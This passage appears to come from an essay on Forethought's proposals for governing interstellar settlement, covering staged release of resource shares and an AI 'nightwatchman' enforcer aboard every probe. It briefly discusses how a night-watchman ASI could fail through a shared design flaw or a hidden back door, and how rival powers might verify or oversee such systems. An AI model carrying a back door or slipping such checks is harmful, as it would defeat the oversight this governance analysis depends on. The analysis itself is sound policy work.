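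Owners of the first tenth could also grow rich enough to take the rest. A share that doubled in value every year would be worth about a thousand times as much after ten years, and it would double ninety more times within a century if that growth somehow continued. The early owners might then control the later rounds, even though the stages were supposed to correct such inequality. Defenders of stages can answer that each round lets people fix the rules of the one before, which a single division would not, but this works only if the people who want fixes still have enough power to make them.

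The method therefore requires scheduled reviews, like those in the Antarctic and Arctic agreements, and members that remain roughly equal between reviews. The Arctic parties have no reason to expect that one of them will be a thousand times stronger by 2037.

Each release date would be known in advance, as the Oklahoma opening at noon on 22 April 1889 was. Whether a release caused a race would depend on how people received their shares. A lottery or fixed quota would give nobody a reason to hurry, while giving shares to whoever arrived first would repeat the Oklahoma run, except that people would have centuries to prepare.

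### An enforcer on every probe

The other proposals leave open how to punish a cheat many light years away. Forethought's proposal to put a nightwatchman aboard every probe would deal with this problem. Enforcement from home would be difficult because of the delay in communication. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, but a message to the nearest star would take more than four years at the speed of light.

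The enforcer would watch large industrial sites, and perhaps every one in the system, for signs of superweapons or unauthorised launches. Otherwise it would let settlers govern themselves. It could accept new rules from a legitimate authority on Earth, for instance after a vote, until the expansion of the universe cut off contact. Forethought also suggests the machines could switch themselves off once settlement was complete and galaxies could no longer affect one another.

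The agreements on Antarctica and the Donut Hole were credible because someone could check compliance. This proposal also relies on checks, but adds an enforcer that would act on what it found.

Its main weakness is the risk of a shared flaw, which depends on the number of designs. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw and every probe carries the same one, there is a 1 per cent chance that all the enforcers fail together. With twenty independent designs, total failure is almost impossible, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to about 18 per cent. Twenty designs are safer if a failure means that settlers seize a few neighbouring stars, but one design is safer if a single unguarded star could destroy everything, because any failure would then be total.

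Forethought replies that engineers with far better tools could prove that a system follows a narrow set of rules. Governments would also have to believe the proof. *A night-watchman ASI* proposes that the major powers first agree in writing on the system's duties and then inspect its training closely enough to rule out a back door. If they could not trust a single system, the United States and China might each build one, with China's overseeing America and its allies and America's overseeing everyone else. The proposal does not settle what would happen if the two systems disagreed.

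Forethought does not think that slow probes, or ones that can't copy themselves, need an enforcer unless they carry technology that could cause a wider catastrophe. But an enforcer would have to be ready before anyone launched a probe that could win a race, because an enforcer sent later might never catch up or might be outmatched. Announcing this requirement would give anyone close to building such a probe a reason to launch first. Governments could reduce that risk by taking control of large launch sites and power sources before announcing the rule, while the machines capable of interstellar travel were still on Earth or near the Sun, where inspectors could reach them.
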